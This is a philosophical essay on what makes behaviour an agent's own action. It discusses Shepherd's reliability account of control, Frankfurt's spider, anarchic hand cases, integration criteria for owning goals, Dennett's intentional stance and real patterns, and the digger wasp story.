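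John Bishop's account of control does better here because it requires that, over a wide enough range, a different intention would have led to correspondingly different behaviour. But such accounts face counterexamples. Scott Sehon describes a pitcher who means to move his arm at 70 miles per hour and succeeds, but who would have moved it at the same speed if he had meant 69 or 71. Erasmus Mayr describes a man who can wiggle his ears in only one way. Both men act, even though small changes in their intentions would not change what they do. Shepherd's account can count both as acting because they succeed reliably. It seems best to require both that the agent succeed reliably with the plan he has and that his behaviour change with his plans as far as his abilities allow.

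The reliably frightened climber also shows a gap between the three clauses and Shepherd's own causal condition. The condition requires a state to have its effect at least partly because its content sets out a way to proceed, while the influence clause requires only that the state be among the causes. The content of the climber's intention explains why he is frightened, but his hand opens because of the fright, not because that content sets out a way to proceed. Success rates alone can't capture this part of the condition. That requires an account of how content can be a cause, such as the one Dretske tried to give.

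### Wu and the choice among many responses

Wayne Wu tries to identify the right route directly. Someone with both hands free and a cup and a telephone in front of her could reach for either object with either hand. Wu holds that an agent must link one target to one response before acting, though not necessarily by deliberating. He calls this the many-many problem. An intention solves it by biasing what attention selects, and attention then connects the selected target to a response. A creature that could respond to a given stimulus in only one way would have only reflexes, and Wu denies that it would be an agent.

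This seems to deal with the climber, because his intention did not select the opening of his hand from among the things he could have done. One of Shepherd's two complaints is that there are many kinds of agents and actions, and a link between intention and attention found in humans, perhaps only in some of their actions, is unlikely to set the standard for them all.

The other complaint is about Wu's requirement that the intention direct "appropriate" coupling between target and response. Attention can go wrong just as movement can. Suppose the climber's intention alarms him, the alarm pulls his attention to the rope, and his hand opens. If this coupling is inappropriate, Wu has to explain why, which again requires saying what separates control from accident. If every coupling that leads to the intended result is appropriate, the word adds nothing and some lucky successes will count as control.

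Shepherd's criticism is convincing if Wu's account is meant to solve the problem of deviance. It does less damage to the idea that an agent must be able to respond to the same thing in more than one way, because that idea isn't about luck. Wu would say that a creature with only fixed reflexes never acts, even if it were extremely reliable. Shepherd's three clauses don't exclude such a creature.

### Clumsy successes and well-chosen circumstances

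Kim Frost, the other critic at the symposium, argued that people can do something intentionally even if they could hardly ever do it again. The example comes from Shepherd's own book. Near the end of Shepherd's last high-school basketball game, with his team one point ahead, a nervous opponent jumped with his back to the basket and flipped the ball up from near his thigh. A strange spin carried it over the rim and in. Shepherd says that making the shot was not an intentional action. Frost grants that it was clumsy and that most repeat attempts would have missed, but argues that it was quite unlike winning a lottery, because the player threw the ball towards the basket knowing where it was.

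Frost's other example is a would-be murderer with late-stage Parkinson's disease, who fires jerkily and blindly into a dark room where he hopes his victim is. He has no reliable way of hitting anyone. If he kills his victim, though, it is first-degree murder, and Frost thinks we might reasonably want a theory to classify the killing as intentional. If it is intentional, an agent can cause a result in the right way with almost no control over it, so we could not explain "the right way" in terms of control.

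Shepherd replied that clumsy actions can involve some control, and that the amount of control an intentional action requires varies from case to case. He still denied that the player made the shot intentionally, but allowed that parts of what the player did were intentional. As for the murderer, Shepherd did not think moral judgements should guide a theory of intentional action. He thought people might be fully responsible for things they did not, strictly speaking, do intentionally.

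The reply about the basketball player is good because the measure of control supports it. The player might get the ball near the rim in most attempts and through it in very few. The murderer is a harder case. In the book, Shepherd considers an agent who succeeds only 4% of the time, and says that if the same pathway leads to the hits and the misses, both are non-deviant, although the hits owe something to luck. It is hard to see why the gunman, or even Frankie, should be treated differently. The range clause uses the phrase "sufficiently normal", but the account doesn't specify whether one success in 25 is sufficient.

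In the 2013 paper, Shepherd holds that if a hit and a miss differ only because of noise, the agent exercised the same degree of control in both. On this principle, Frankie's home run showed no more control than his misses with the same sort of swing. This reduces the difficulty because we can reach that conclusion without deciding whether to call the home run deviant.

Frost's second objection is about how we choose the circumstances. To build a causal model of an agent, we need a great deal of background knowledge. Frost suspects that this includes already knowing whether the case is deviant, and observes that Shepherd doesn't try to show otherwise. If we treat the climber's tendency to go limp with fright as fixed, his route to letting go is reliable, but if we let that tendency vary, so that he sometimes clenches his fist instead, the route is unreliable. Shepherd's rule is to start from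 the agent as he actually was, which seems to favour treating the tendency as fixed. Someone who let it vary might do so because she already thought fright was the wrong kind of cause.

Frost concluded that Shepherd had moved past the problem of deviance without solving it. Shepherd was fairly happy to accept this. He thought that philosophers who look for a special kind of causation that cannot go astray are looking for magic, and that a good way of getting past the problem is all the solution we need. This may be a fair answer to Rowland Stout, who holds that a better metaphysics of causation rules out deviant chains. But it doesn't answer the narrower complaint about choosing the circumstances.

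### A heater that succeeds by luck

With a machine, we can choose the circumstances without relying on any idea of intentional action. The room described earlier settles 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature when its heater gives a steady 2,000 W. On a day when it is 0°C outside, someone turns the dial of an integral controller to 20°C, and a surge of current jams the heater at 2,000 W. The room settles at 20°C, the temperature on the dial, because of a jam that the setting helped to cause.

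The jammed heater is a mechanical version of the climber's case. The setting helped cause the result, and the result is normal for the device, which usually brings the room to the temperature on its dial. But the setting did not cause the result in the normal way. The table gives the temperature the room would settle at on five different days with the jammed heater, with the same controller in working order, and with the proportional controller that supplies 400 W per degree of error.

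| Outside | Jammed at 2,000 W | Proportional control | Integral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10°C | 10°C | 14°C | 20°C, using 3,000 W |
| −5°C | 15°C | 15°C | 20°C, using 2,500 W |
| 0°C | 20°C | 16°C | 20°C, using 2,000 W |
| 5°C | 25°C | 17°C | 20°C, using 1,500 W |
| 10°C | 30°C | 18°C | 20°C, using 1,000 W |
| Days at 20°C | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Days within 5 degrees of 20°C | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

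On the day when it is 0°C outside, the jammed heater and the working integral controller both use 2,000 W and the room is at 20°C with either one, so someone who measured only power and room temperature could not tell them apart. The other four days show that only the integral controller controls the temperature.

The proportional controller supports Shepherd's refusal to reduce control to one number. It does worse than a broken heater if only exactly 20°C counts as success, but better if anything within five degrees counts.

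The choice of days matters too. If all five days were at 0°C, the jammed heater would succeed on all of them. The integral controller would fail on any day colder than −20°C if its heater could give no more than 4,000 W. But we can choose the days by looking up the local weather, so Frost's worry about circularity hardly arises here.

Reliability therefore separates control from luck, in machines as well as in people, but it does not by itself separate agents from other controllers. The integral controller holds the room at its set point on all five days, while Bill hits the bullseye 11 times in 100, yet that does not make the controller more of an agent than Bill. Shepherd's definition applies only to agents with plan-states, and the controller's setting is not a plan-state. Without those restrictions, the definition fits the controller very well. Wu's condition would exclude the controller,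 because its one sensor drives its one output by a fixed rule.

Paul reads Shepherd's book as putting the lower limit of agency somewhere between a single-celled paramecium and a wasp. Reliability cannot be the reason for that limit, because a paramecium probably finds food far more often than Frankie hits home runs.

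## The spider's legs and the human pupil

When the light fades, your pupils widen, but this is not something you do. The movement has an obvious purpose, since it helps you to see, and it happens far more reliably than Bill hits the bullseye. The pupil is part of a negative feedback loop in which a wider opening lets more light reach the retina, and more light makes the pupil narrow. An adult's pupil can be anywhere from about 2 to 8 millimetres across, so the area that admits light can vary about sixteenfold.

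Harry Frankfurt used this example in *The Problem of Action* (1978) to argue that purposeful movement is not enough for action. Shepherd and Mylopoulos recount in *Unconscious Perception and Central Coordinating Agency* (2021) that Frankfurt wanted a theory of action to explain both what guided behaviour is and when the guidance comes from the agent rather than from "some local process going on within the agent's body".

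Speaks (2009) sets out the three resulting levels in *Objections to Davidson’s early causal theory*. Purposive behaviour is any movement whose course is guided. An intentional movement is purposive behaviour that the agent guides, and an intentional action is an intentional movement that the agent makes more or less deliberately and self-consciously. The widening of a pupil is only purposive. Frankfurt thought that a spider's walking is an intentional movement, although spiders do not deliberate.

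### Guidance and whose it is

Frankfurt compares a spider walking along the ground with one whose legs make similar movements because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. The first spider moves its legs, but the second does not, because the guidance comes from outside its body. The mechanism that controls a person's pupils is inside the body, but the person does not guide their movement, so an inner source of guidance is not enough to make a movement the person's own.

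For Frankfurt, a movement is guided when something is ready to correct it, even if no correction is ever needed. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but she is still guiding the car because she would intervene if necessary. Speaks presents this as Frankfurt's answer to causal theorists who say that guidance is just causation that continues throughout the movement.

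The driver's intention to get down the hill safely probably causes her to watch the road and keep her hands near the wheel. If it caused nothing, as it may seem to, and Frankfurt is right that she is guiding the car, Shepherd's causal condition might be too strong. Being ready to respond doesn't settle whose guidance it is, since the muscles of the iris are ready to respond too. Frankfurt says that the person cannot be identified with the mechanism that widens the pupil, which leaves open what would identify a person with a mechanism.

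Even guidance that clearly comes from the agent may not be enough to make a movement an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who uses her right arm to push her paralysed left arm along a path. She guides both arms, but the left arm's movement is only an effect of what she does with the right, just as a light coming on is an effect of flipping a switch. You can widen your pupils in the same indirect way by turning off a lamp. Direct guidance is hard to define. Mele suggested that the intention must govern the movement without producing another action that governs the movement. But on some accounts the muscle contractions that raise an arm are themselves actions, in which case hardly any limb movement would be directly guided.

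Frankfurt also used the spider to argue against theories that explain action by intention. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture slides, reconstructs his argument as follows. Spiders do some things and merely undergo others, and the contrast is the same in humans. Spiders have no intentions, so intention cannot explain the contrast in their case. If the contrast is the same, intention cannot explain it in humans either.

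The doubtful step is the last one. A bird and a balloon stay up for different reasons, and the explanation of action might likewise differ between spiders and people. Shepherd needs this reply less than Davidson does, because a plan-state can be an urge or a motor representation, which some spiders may have. In experiments that Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson published in 1997, jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* looked from a raised perch at some prey and two walkways, only one of which led to the prey. They then climbed down and usually took the right walkway. Something in the spider must have kept the result of that inspection for later use, which requires more than a fixed response to a present stimulus.

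### A person and her parts

Daniel Dennett introduced the terms "personal" and "sub-personal" in *Content and Consciousness* (1969). According to Drayson's *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, they were meant to defend a method that psychologists had begun using in the 1960s. Psychologists would break a capacity such as seeing depth into smaller ones, like telling two inputs apart, and assign each to a subsystem. Critics objected that only whole people judge or remember, and that explaining an intelligent person by intelligent parts leads to a regress. Dennett answered that each layer of parts can be less intelligent than the one above, until the remaining tasks are so simple that we can describe them without mental terms. We can therefore say that a person prefers Mexican food and also, in an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that certain neurons prefer a certain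 frequency.

Drayson stresses that this distinction is between two kinds of explanation, and that it doesn't specify how the states in one are related to the states in the other. Dennett seems to have had more than one view of this. According to *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* (2026), a conference abstract, he thought we change the subject if we move from a person's pain to the nerves involved. But he held that something is my real reason only if an event with that content is among the information-processing events that cause what I do. On that view, a basketball player's intention to score is hers and is also an event in some part of her. Shepherd's ownership condition therefore can't simply exclude every state that a part of the agent has.

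Shepherd mentions a second distinction that might work, from Stich's *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978). A subdoxastic state helps to produce beliefs but is not itself a belief. Stich says beliefs have two features such states lack. People can normally become conscious of what they believe and report it, and almost any belief can combine with others to yield new beliefs.

Stich cites an experiment in which Bela Julesz showed people two copies of a random dot pattern, one to each eye. When Julesz shifted a section of one copy sideways, people saw that section in front of the rest or behind it, but could not say why. Their visual systems must have registered the difference between the two images, yet they had no belief about it. Stich also cites an experiment in which E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of a girl, identical except that Hess had enlarged her pupils in one. The men found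 her more attractive in that one but couldn't explain why. Some might have noticed her pupils if someone had asked, so Stich puts more weight on the second feature of such states, their isolation from inference. A man who consciously believed that her pupils and her earlobes were both larger could conclude that several of her features were larger. The state that swayed Hess's subjects could not contribute to that inference.

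Blood pressure regulation counts as control on any definition. When you stand up, blood collects in your legs, stretch receptors in the arteries of the neck and chest signal less, and within seconds the brainstem speeds up the heart and narrows blood vessels. Dennett observes that we have virtually no access to the information the autonomic nervous system needs for such tasks. Early vision is similar. Westfall notes in *Constructing Persons* that the visual system treats scenes as lit from above when it interprets a shaded patch as a bump or a hollow. You probably also believe that light usually comes from above, but your visual system doesn't use that belief, and in some illusions its output conflicts with what you believe.

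Beliefs can still affect blood pressure, which rises if you believe that a bear is chasing you. But it doesn't rise just because you believe that a rise would help. If you feel faint and know that your blood pressure is low, this knowledge doesn't narrow your blood vessels, though it may lead you to lie down, which is an action. Stich's distinction concerns beliefs, whereas the ownership condition concerns states that set goals. For these states, the ability to draw on beliefs about how to achieve the goal seems to be what matters.

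### Movements that patients disown

People's limb movements usually match their goals so closely that it is hard to see what ownership adds. Patients with anarchic hand provide a test. In this condition, which usually follows damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes or to the fibres joining the two halves of the brain, a hand reaches for things and uses them against the patient's wishes. Sergio Della Sala and colleagues described a woman whose hand, to her dismay, took some leftover fish bones at dinner and put them in her mouth. The patients know that the hand is theirs but deny that they are moving it.

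Much of the evidence consists of case descriptions like this, but Jane Riddoch, Glyn Humphreys and colleagues tested one patient experimentally in 1998. They asked her to pick up cups on her left with her left hand and cups on her right with her right, and varied which way the handle pointed. She often used the wrong hand when the handle pointed toward that hand. She made fewer errors when the cup was upside down or when they asked her to point instead of grasp. A familiar object in its usual position seems to have triggered a familiar movement, and her intention to follow the instructions only partly controlled it.

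In the fish-bone case, a state in the woman's motor system apparently specified a reach, a grasp and a movement to the mouth, and guided the hand through them. If that state was a motor representation of the kind Shepherd allows as a plan-state, it met the content and causal conditions, yet she did not eat the bones intentionally. The ownership condition can explain why, and I know of no case that supports that condition better. Someone could object that the state did not represent a goal at all.

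The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on people with epilepsy while they were awake, and could make a patient's hand move by electrically stimulating the motor cortex. When he asked about the movement, patients would answer, "I didn't do that. You did." Someone else had caused the movement, much as when the spider's legs are pulled by strings.

Such reports should not be treated as decisive, though. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues described seven patients whose brains they had stimulated during surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex gave patients an urge to move, and with a stronger current they believed they had moved, although sensors detected no muscle activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex moved their limbs or mouth, but they firmly denied having moved. The feeling of acting can therefore occur when nothing has moved, so it cannot be what makes a movement the agent's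 own.

The urges in the first group also suggest that whether a state is a person's own does not depend on what caused it. If a patient had then moved her hand because she felt the urge to, most of us would say that she had acted, even though a surgeon had caused the urge.

### The circle

Shepherd returns to ownership when discussing idle movements, such as wiggling one's toes while reading. Brian O'Shaughnessy placed these between intentional action and mere happening. Shepherd thinks each must be one or the other, depending on whether it comes from "central psychological states that we should attribute to the agent". He uses his own twitching as he writes as an example. A twitch that comes from an urge to move, perhaps because he is uncomfortable, is a trivial intentional action, but it isn't an action at all if it comes from noise in the motor cortex or a reflex further down. He leaves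 it to science to determine whether the low-level commands that carry out an action also belong to the agent's plan.

This is useful when we already know we are dealing with an agent. It is much less useful for deciding whether a spider or a thermostat is one, because we would have to identify agents before we could apply the test, which is the circularity mentioned at the start.

We could avoid the circle by letting "agent" mean whatever system we are considering, but then the condition would exclude almost nothing. A thermostat's setting belongs to the thermostat as a whole, and the state that moved the woman's hand belongs to her motor system if that is all we consider. The answer would depend on where we drew the boundary, which is also a problem for AI systems with several parts.

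Shepherd could reply that the book calls its view "not exactly reductionist" and leaves more exact criteria to detailed accounts of particular agents' psychology. That is reasonable for a theory of how agents control their behaviour, but a test for agency needs those criteria from the start.

Westfall doubts that any single functional criterion could pick out everything personal, because people have pains, moods, skills and character traits as well as beliefs. Westfall proposes instead that personal states are those of the kinds recognised by folk psychology, our everyday way of understanding people. On this view, whether a spider owns its goals would depend partly on how human beings think about minds. But the ownership condition needs a less general criterion than the one Westfall doubts we can find, because it has to sort only states that set goals. A criterion for those might work even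 if it didn't cover moods.

### Integration and Hurley's islands

Under one such criterion, integration, a goal belongs to the whole system if it can combine with many of the system's other states to select what the system does. Stich's version, which requires that any belief can combine with any other, is too demanding here because few animals meet it. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley describes a weaker kind of integration that she considers enough for an animal to have reasons of its own.

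Hurley starts with a rat that has learned to approach the place where food appears. The rat keeps approaching even if doing so now causes the experimenter to withhold the food. It approaches less if it is full or has come to associate the food with nausea. Its behaviour is sensitive to how much the food is worth to it but not to whether approaching is a way of getting it. Hurley follows Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson in denying that such a response is an intentional action. An intentional agent can pursue one end by various means, and can switch when it learns that one no longer works. It is also subject to norms, in that it can make mistakes by its own standards, such as choosing a means that defeats its end.

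None of this requires concepts that the animal can apply in any context. Hurley thinks animals may have "islands of practical rationality", reasons they can act on in some settings and not in others. Sarah Boysen's chimpanzees seem to fit the description. When a chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, another chimpanzee received that dish, so the first could get more by pointing to the smaller amount. The chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger one. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals they had learned, they pointed to the smaller number, but they failed again when the sweets returned.

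Requiring this kind of integration gives plausible results. The player's intention to score can combine with what she sees, her beliefs about the defenders and her wish to protect a sore ankle. The signal that widens her pupils can't combine with any of these to guide what she does. The woman's hand coordinated sight with grasping, but what she wanted to eat had no effect on it. A thermostat also fails, because it has no other goals or beliefs to combine with its setting, and we can reach this result without first deciding whether it is an agent.

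The integration criterion has two drawbacks. Integration comes in degrees, so the criterion is unlikely to give a sharp boundary. It would also allow, in principle, for two agents in one body, if the states controlling an anarchic hand were as well integrated with each other as the patient's own states are.

Some states are isolated from the rest of your mind but still belong to you. A later piece with the same title as Stich's, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a case in which you consciously judge that a certain rule of grammar holds, and believe that if it does then Chomsky is mistaken, but are not disposed to draw the conclusion. It would be natural to say that you believe the rule and are being irrational. Similarly, an urge to bite your nails is still yours even if it persists despite all your good resolutions. We might say that it belongs to you because you can resist it,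 hide it or plan around it, which is a modest kind of integration, but this makes the criterion quite loose.

### Central coordination

Another repair appeals to whatever coordinates the agent's behaviour. In *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, Phillips and Block attribute to Burge the idea that a representation typically belongs to the individual if its content is available to "central, coordinating agency". Phillips has used this idea to argue that many supposed cases of unconscious perception belong only to the visual system.

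The disputed cases show how much can happen between an intention and a movement. In a 1991 experiment by Umberto Castiello and colleagues, people reached for a target that suddenly jumped to one side, and said "tah!" when they noticed. Their hands had begun to adjust more than 300 milliseconds earlier. DF, a patient with brain damage, could turn her hand correctly to post a card through a slanted slot. When researchers asked her to draw the slot, she seemed to guess its angle. Phillips attributes the visual states that guide such adjustments to a subsystem, partly because scientists compare it to an automatic pilot or a heat-seeking missile.

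Shepherd and Mylopoulos reply that an automatic process can still be part of what the agent does. Skilled people train themselves to respond automatically, and someone reaching for a cup may intend the reach without intending its exact speed or path. That seems right. The woman reaching for fish bones and the volunteer correcting his reach both make fast, unplanned adjustments, but only the volunteer's serve something he is trying to do.

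They then propose a sufficient condition. A representation belongs to an agent if it is available to the agent's central coordinating agency, which means that the agent can exploit it for guidance. The agent can do so if the representation is disposed to contribute to the agent's exercise of control, partly because it is "coherently sensitive" to the content of the other states involved in that control, or they are coherently sensitive to its content. Sensitivity alone is not enough. Hess found that people's pupils widen when they do mental arithmetic, so pupils are sensitive to mental activity, but the widening doesn't help people do the arithmetic.

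As a test for agency, however, this is circular again. Whether a state belongs to the agent depends on the agent's exercise of control, and on Shepherd's account an agent exercises control only when behaviour serves a state that belongs to the agent. This isn't a problem for Shepherd and Mylopoulos, since their subjects are human beings and they want to know which perceptual states belong to a human agent. Anyone who doesn't yet know whether spiders are agents would have to describe central coordination in other terms, perhaps as whatever process settles conflicts between the things an animal could do next, which would again be a form of integration.

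### The whole organism

We can't tell whether a goal belongs to an agent just by asking whether we can attribute it, or the behaviour it produces, to the whole organism. We say that people digest their lunch, sneeze and blush, so this test is too broad without further restrictions. Westfall suspects that "Noam digests" is just a loose way of talking, but we need the criterion we are looking for to separate loose attributions from serious ones.

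Requiring the whole body to move does not work either. Someone having a seizure may thrash every limb without acting, and someone who crooks a finger to call a waiter is acting but barely moves. Burge's version, which requires behaviour to come from the organism's central capacities, correctly excludes the seizure, but as we saw with *E. coli*, it is hard to say what those capacities are in a simple organism. Integration could fill that gap too, by explaining what makes some capacities central. It would not require being alive, so anyone who thinks that only organisms can own goals needs a separate argument.

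### Taking part in one's own action

David Velleman asked for more than any of these repairs provide. In his 1992 example, a man meets an old friend to settle a minor difference, loses his temper and ends the friendship. Later he realises that old grievances had hardened into a resolve to break with his friend, and that this resolve had shaped what he said. He may feel that his resentment was speaking and not he himself. His desires caused what he said, and not necessarily in a deviant way, but in Velleman's view the man himself did not take part as an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Velleman concluded that some mental attitude must play the role of the agent. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which a person cannot disown the way he can disown a grudge.

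A spider presumably has no such desire, so by this standard it would take no part in its own walking. But Velleman was describing human action at its best. He was developing Frankfurt's work on disowned desires, and Frankfurt had used the ability to reflect on one's motives to distinguish persons from other agents. Mele objects to the proposal even for human beings, because agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these things. A desire can therefore play the role of the agent only metaphorically. For Mele, a human agent is simply a human being who acts, so the man took part, however defectively.

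The anarchic hand supports Mele's view here, because it shows a case in which a person takes no part in the action. The man in Velleman's example heard his friend's answers and chose his words to suit them. If he had learned halfway through that his friend was seriously ill, he might well have stopped. The woman at dinner knew she did not want to eat fish bones, but her hand kept putting them in her mouth.

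## The chess computer and the intentional stance

All three of Shepherd's conditions concern states inside a system, and it is often hard to tell whether a spider, a bacterium or even a thermostat has the right ones. Daniel Dennett's theory starts from prediction instead. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett imagines playing chess against a computer and trying to work out its next move.

### Three ways to predict a move

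Suppose you leave your queen where the computer's bishop can take it, and you would get nothing in return. The computer will almost certainly take the queen, and you could predict this in three ways.

From the physical stance, you predict the chess computer's move by finding the electrical state of every component and applying the laws of physics to work out what the machine will print. From the design stance, you ignore the electronics and follow the program's instructions, assuming that every part works as designed. From the intentional stance, you treat the computer as a rational player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, so you expect it to take an undefended queen.

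To compare the effort each kind of prediction takes, suppose the computer runs for a minute, executes a million instructions per second, and changes the state of a thousand components with each instruction. Suppose also that you work through the physical and design predictions by hand, at one step per second.

| Stance | What you need to know | What the prediction costs | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
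| Physical | The state of every component and the laws of physics | 60 billion steps, or about 1,900 years | A mistake about the components |
| Design | The program | 60 million steps, or nearly two years | A breakdown |
| Intentional | The position, the rules of chess and the aim of winning | A few seconds | A breakdown or a badly designed program |

Predicting a move from the intentional stance takes the least effort but is also the riskiest, because it assumes both that the machine works and that its program plays well. If someone has unplugged the computer, you can predict that no move is coming only from the physical stance. Dennett sees no conflict between the stances. The same person can use the intentional stance to play against the machine, the design stance to improve its program and the physical stance to repair it.

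Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. Today's best programs beat every human player, which limits the intentional stance too, because you can't predict the best move if you can't find it. But you would still expect such a program to take a free queen and to win the game.

### From prediction to belief

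Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the steps of the intentional stance in order:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do whatever furthers its goals in the light of its beliefs.

We work out what a system ought to believe by asking which truths matter to its interests and which of those its experience has made available. We work out what it ought to want by asking what is good for it, or what it believes is good for it. False beliefs and self-destructive desires need a special explanation. We start by assuming the system is perfectly rational and lower our estimate when it acts less rationally than that, as we would with a chess program that kept giving away its knights.

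The intentional stance works well on many animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict that it will go for the cheese without knowing anything about its brain or training. Dennett also describes a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose. If we move the bar an inch further away, and training has only linked a stimulus to a series of movements, the mouse should take four steps and poke its nose into the air. If we assume instead that the mouse wants food and believes that pressing the bar will bring it, we expect it to take a fifth step. That extra step would show the plasticity that Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel made central to goal-directedness, but Dennett takes it as support for talking about beliefs as well as goals.

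In 1971 Dennett did not say that such systems really have beliefs and desires. On his account, we could call what we ascribe to the chess computer "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and make the same predictions. Ten years later he went much further, arguing that any system whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" by ascribing beliefs and desires to it is a believer in the fullest sense. On this view, having beliefs and desires consists in nothing more. To believe that it is raining, for example, is to be such a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

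If Dennett is right, and agents are things that act on their beliefs and desires, the chess computer is a very narrow kind of agent, regardless of what it is made of, who built it or whether it is conscious.

### The lectern and the improved thermostat

One objection to the intentional stance is that it makes everything a believer. Dennett considers the lectern in the room where he first gave the paper as a lecture. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because the stance adds no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

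A thermostat is harder to exclude, since someone who knows nothing about switches can use the intentional stance to predict when the boiler will go off. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, which it calls the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs, and probably no single physiological explanation covers all of these cases and no others. Saying that the animal wanted food unites cases that have nothing else in common. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so that mechanism already unites all the cases that "it wanted the room to be warmer" would explain.

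Dennett does not draw a line there. He first grants the thermostat half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and then removes most of their content. The thermostat has no concept of heat or a boiler. If we connected the same control mechanism to a different sensor and output, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, it believes that something, A, is too F or too G, and that to make A more F it should do K.

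Dennett then imagines improving the device by giving it an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it they are cold. He adds some knowledge of geography, so that it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It can also choose its fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition gives the device's inner states more possible causes and effects, so a state that could once only close a switch might now lead to an order for fuel.

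The additions also reduce the number of other jobs the device could do. A simple thermostat would control a train if we wired it to one, but a device that listens for complaints about the cold and shops for boiler fuel would be unsuited to it. Eventually only one interpretation of the device is sensible in practice, and we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Dennett insists that there is no "magic moment" on the way from the simple thermostat to a system that really represents the world. Human beings are much further along the same scale.

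The improved thermostat also passes tests that the original failed. If an electrician wired it to an air conditioner by mistake, it would detect complaints about the cold and could try something else. Its goal combines with many beliefs to determine its actions, as the integration criterion for ownership requires.

The argument is less convincing for the simplest systems. It shows that we could build a believer by gradually improving a thermostat, but not that the thermostat already believes something. The critics who saw no point in saying that wingless dinosaurs could fly a little might also see no point in saying that a thermostat has beliefs.

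### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that ascribing beliefs succeeds as a prediction strategy because it picks up a pattern that is really there, meaning one that can be used to compress the data. This is his reply to the worry that beliefs are just useful fictions if they are defined as whatever a successful prediction strategy ascribes.

The example is a printed frame of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the frame shows five black squares. Dennett made six such frames and added random noise to them, more to some than to others.

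Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. A shorter message could state the rule and list the exceptions. Ten bits can identify any one of the 900 dots, so if nine dots break the rule, listing them takes 90 bits, plus a few more to state the rule. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series. Dennett accordingly counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

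The saving shrinks as the noise increases. If each dot has a probability p of being wrong, the best possible code for recording the errors needs, on average, about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] bits

This comes to 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong, 422 bits at 10% and 730 bits at 25%. (Listing the exceptions one at a time takes more bits, and at 25% it would take more than 900.) At 50% the formula gives 900 bits, so there is no saving. One of Dennett's frames is this noisy. It came from the same program as the others, but Dennett is reluctant to say that it contains a pattern nobody can detect.

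Describing a person in terms of beliefs and desires is like describing a frame as five black squares with some noise. It leaves out a lot and sometimes misleads, but it is far shorter than a physical description. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that they will duck, and you don't have to trace the light from the brick to their eyes or the signals from their eyes to their muscles.

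Dennett makes the same point with a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Someone who knew only the rule could predict every cell perfectly, but might have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps to find the next move. Someone who recognised that the cells were playing chess could predict the move by looking for the best one. The first person would miss something real about the grid, even though nothing in it was hidden from them and the second person added nothing to its physics.

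I think this is a good argument that the intentional stance describes something in the world, but compression alone doesn't show that it describes a belief. "It rolls to the bottom of the bowl" compresses a marble's behaviour very well, and the rule "on at 19°C, off at 21°C" compresses the behaviour of an on-off thermostat, but neither mentions beliefs. The case for beliefs is strongest where no other short description works nearly as well, as with the chess computer and, even more clearly, with people.

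### A wasp that repeats herself

The digger wasp *Sphex* is a famous case in which the intentional stance seems to fail. She paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She goes inside, apparently to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In the usual story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. The experimenter repeats this forty times, and she never pulls the cricket straight in.

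If the wasp wants the cricket in the burrow and has just checked the burrow, she should believe it is safe and pull the cricket in. This intentional-stance prediction fails forty times in a row, while the design-stance rule "when the cricket is at the entrance, go inside" succeeds every time. Dennett repeatedly used the story as an example of behaviour that looks thoughtful but is mechanical, including in *Elbow Room*, where the wasp represents a fear about our own free will.

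The story is much too simple. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also reported that wasps in another colony pulled the cricket in after a few trials. When George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the experiment on an American species, their wasp went back inside between four and seven times before dragging her prey straight in. Dennett's source seems to have taken the story from a popular science book that mentions the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph, but the version philosophers repeated left it out.

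The most thorough test Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as fifteen places around the burrow. Twelve wasps went back inside every time, and ten broke the routine by pulling the prey in. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. So neither "always go back inside" nor "see through the trick" describes most of the wasps.

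The repetition may also be less stupid than it looks. Brockmann thought it was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that can easily get stuck in the nest. Walter Teschner found that some digger wasps of another genus use the visit to turn round, so they come out head first and can grab their prey. Our prediction failed partly because we thought such a wasp was checking something she already knew, when she was going in to turn round.

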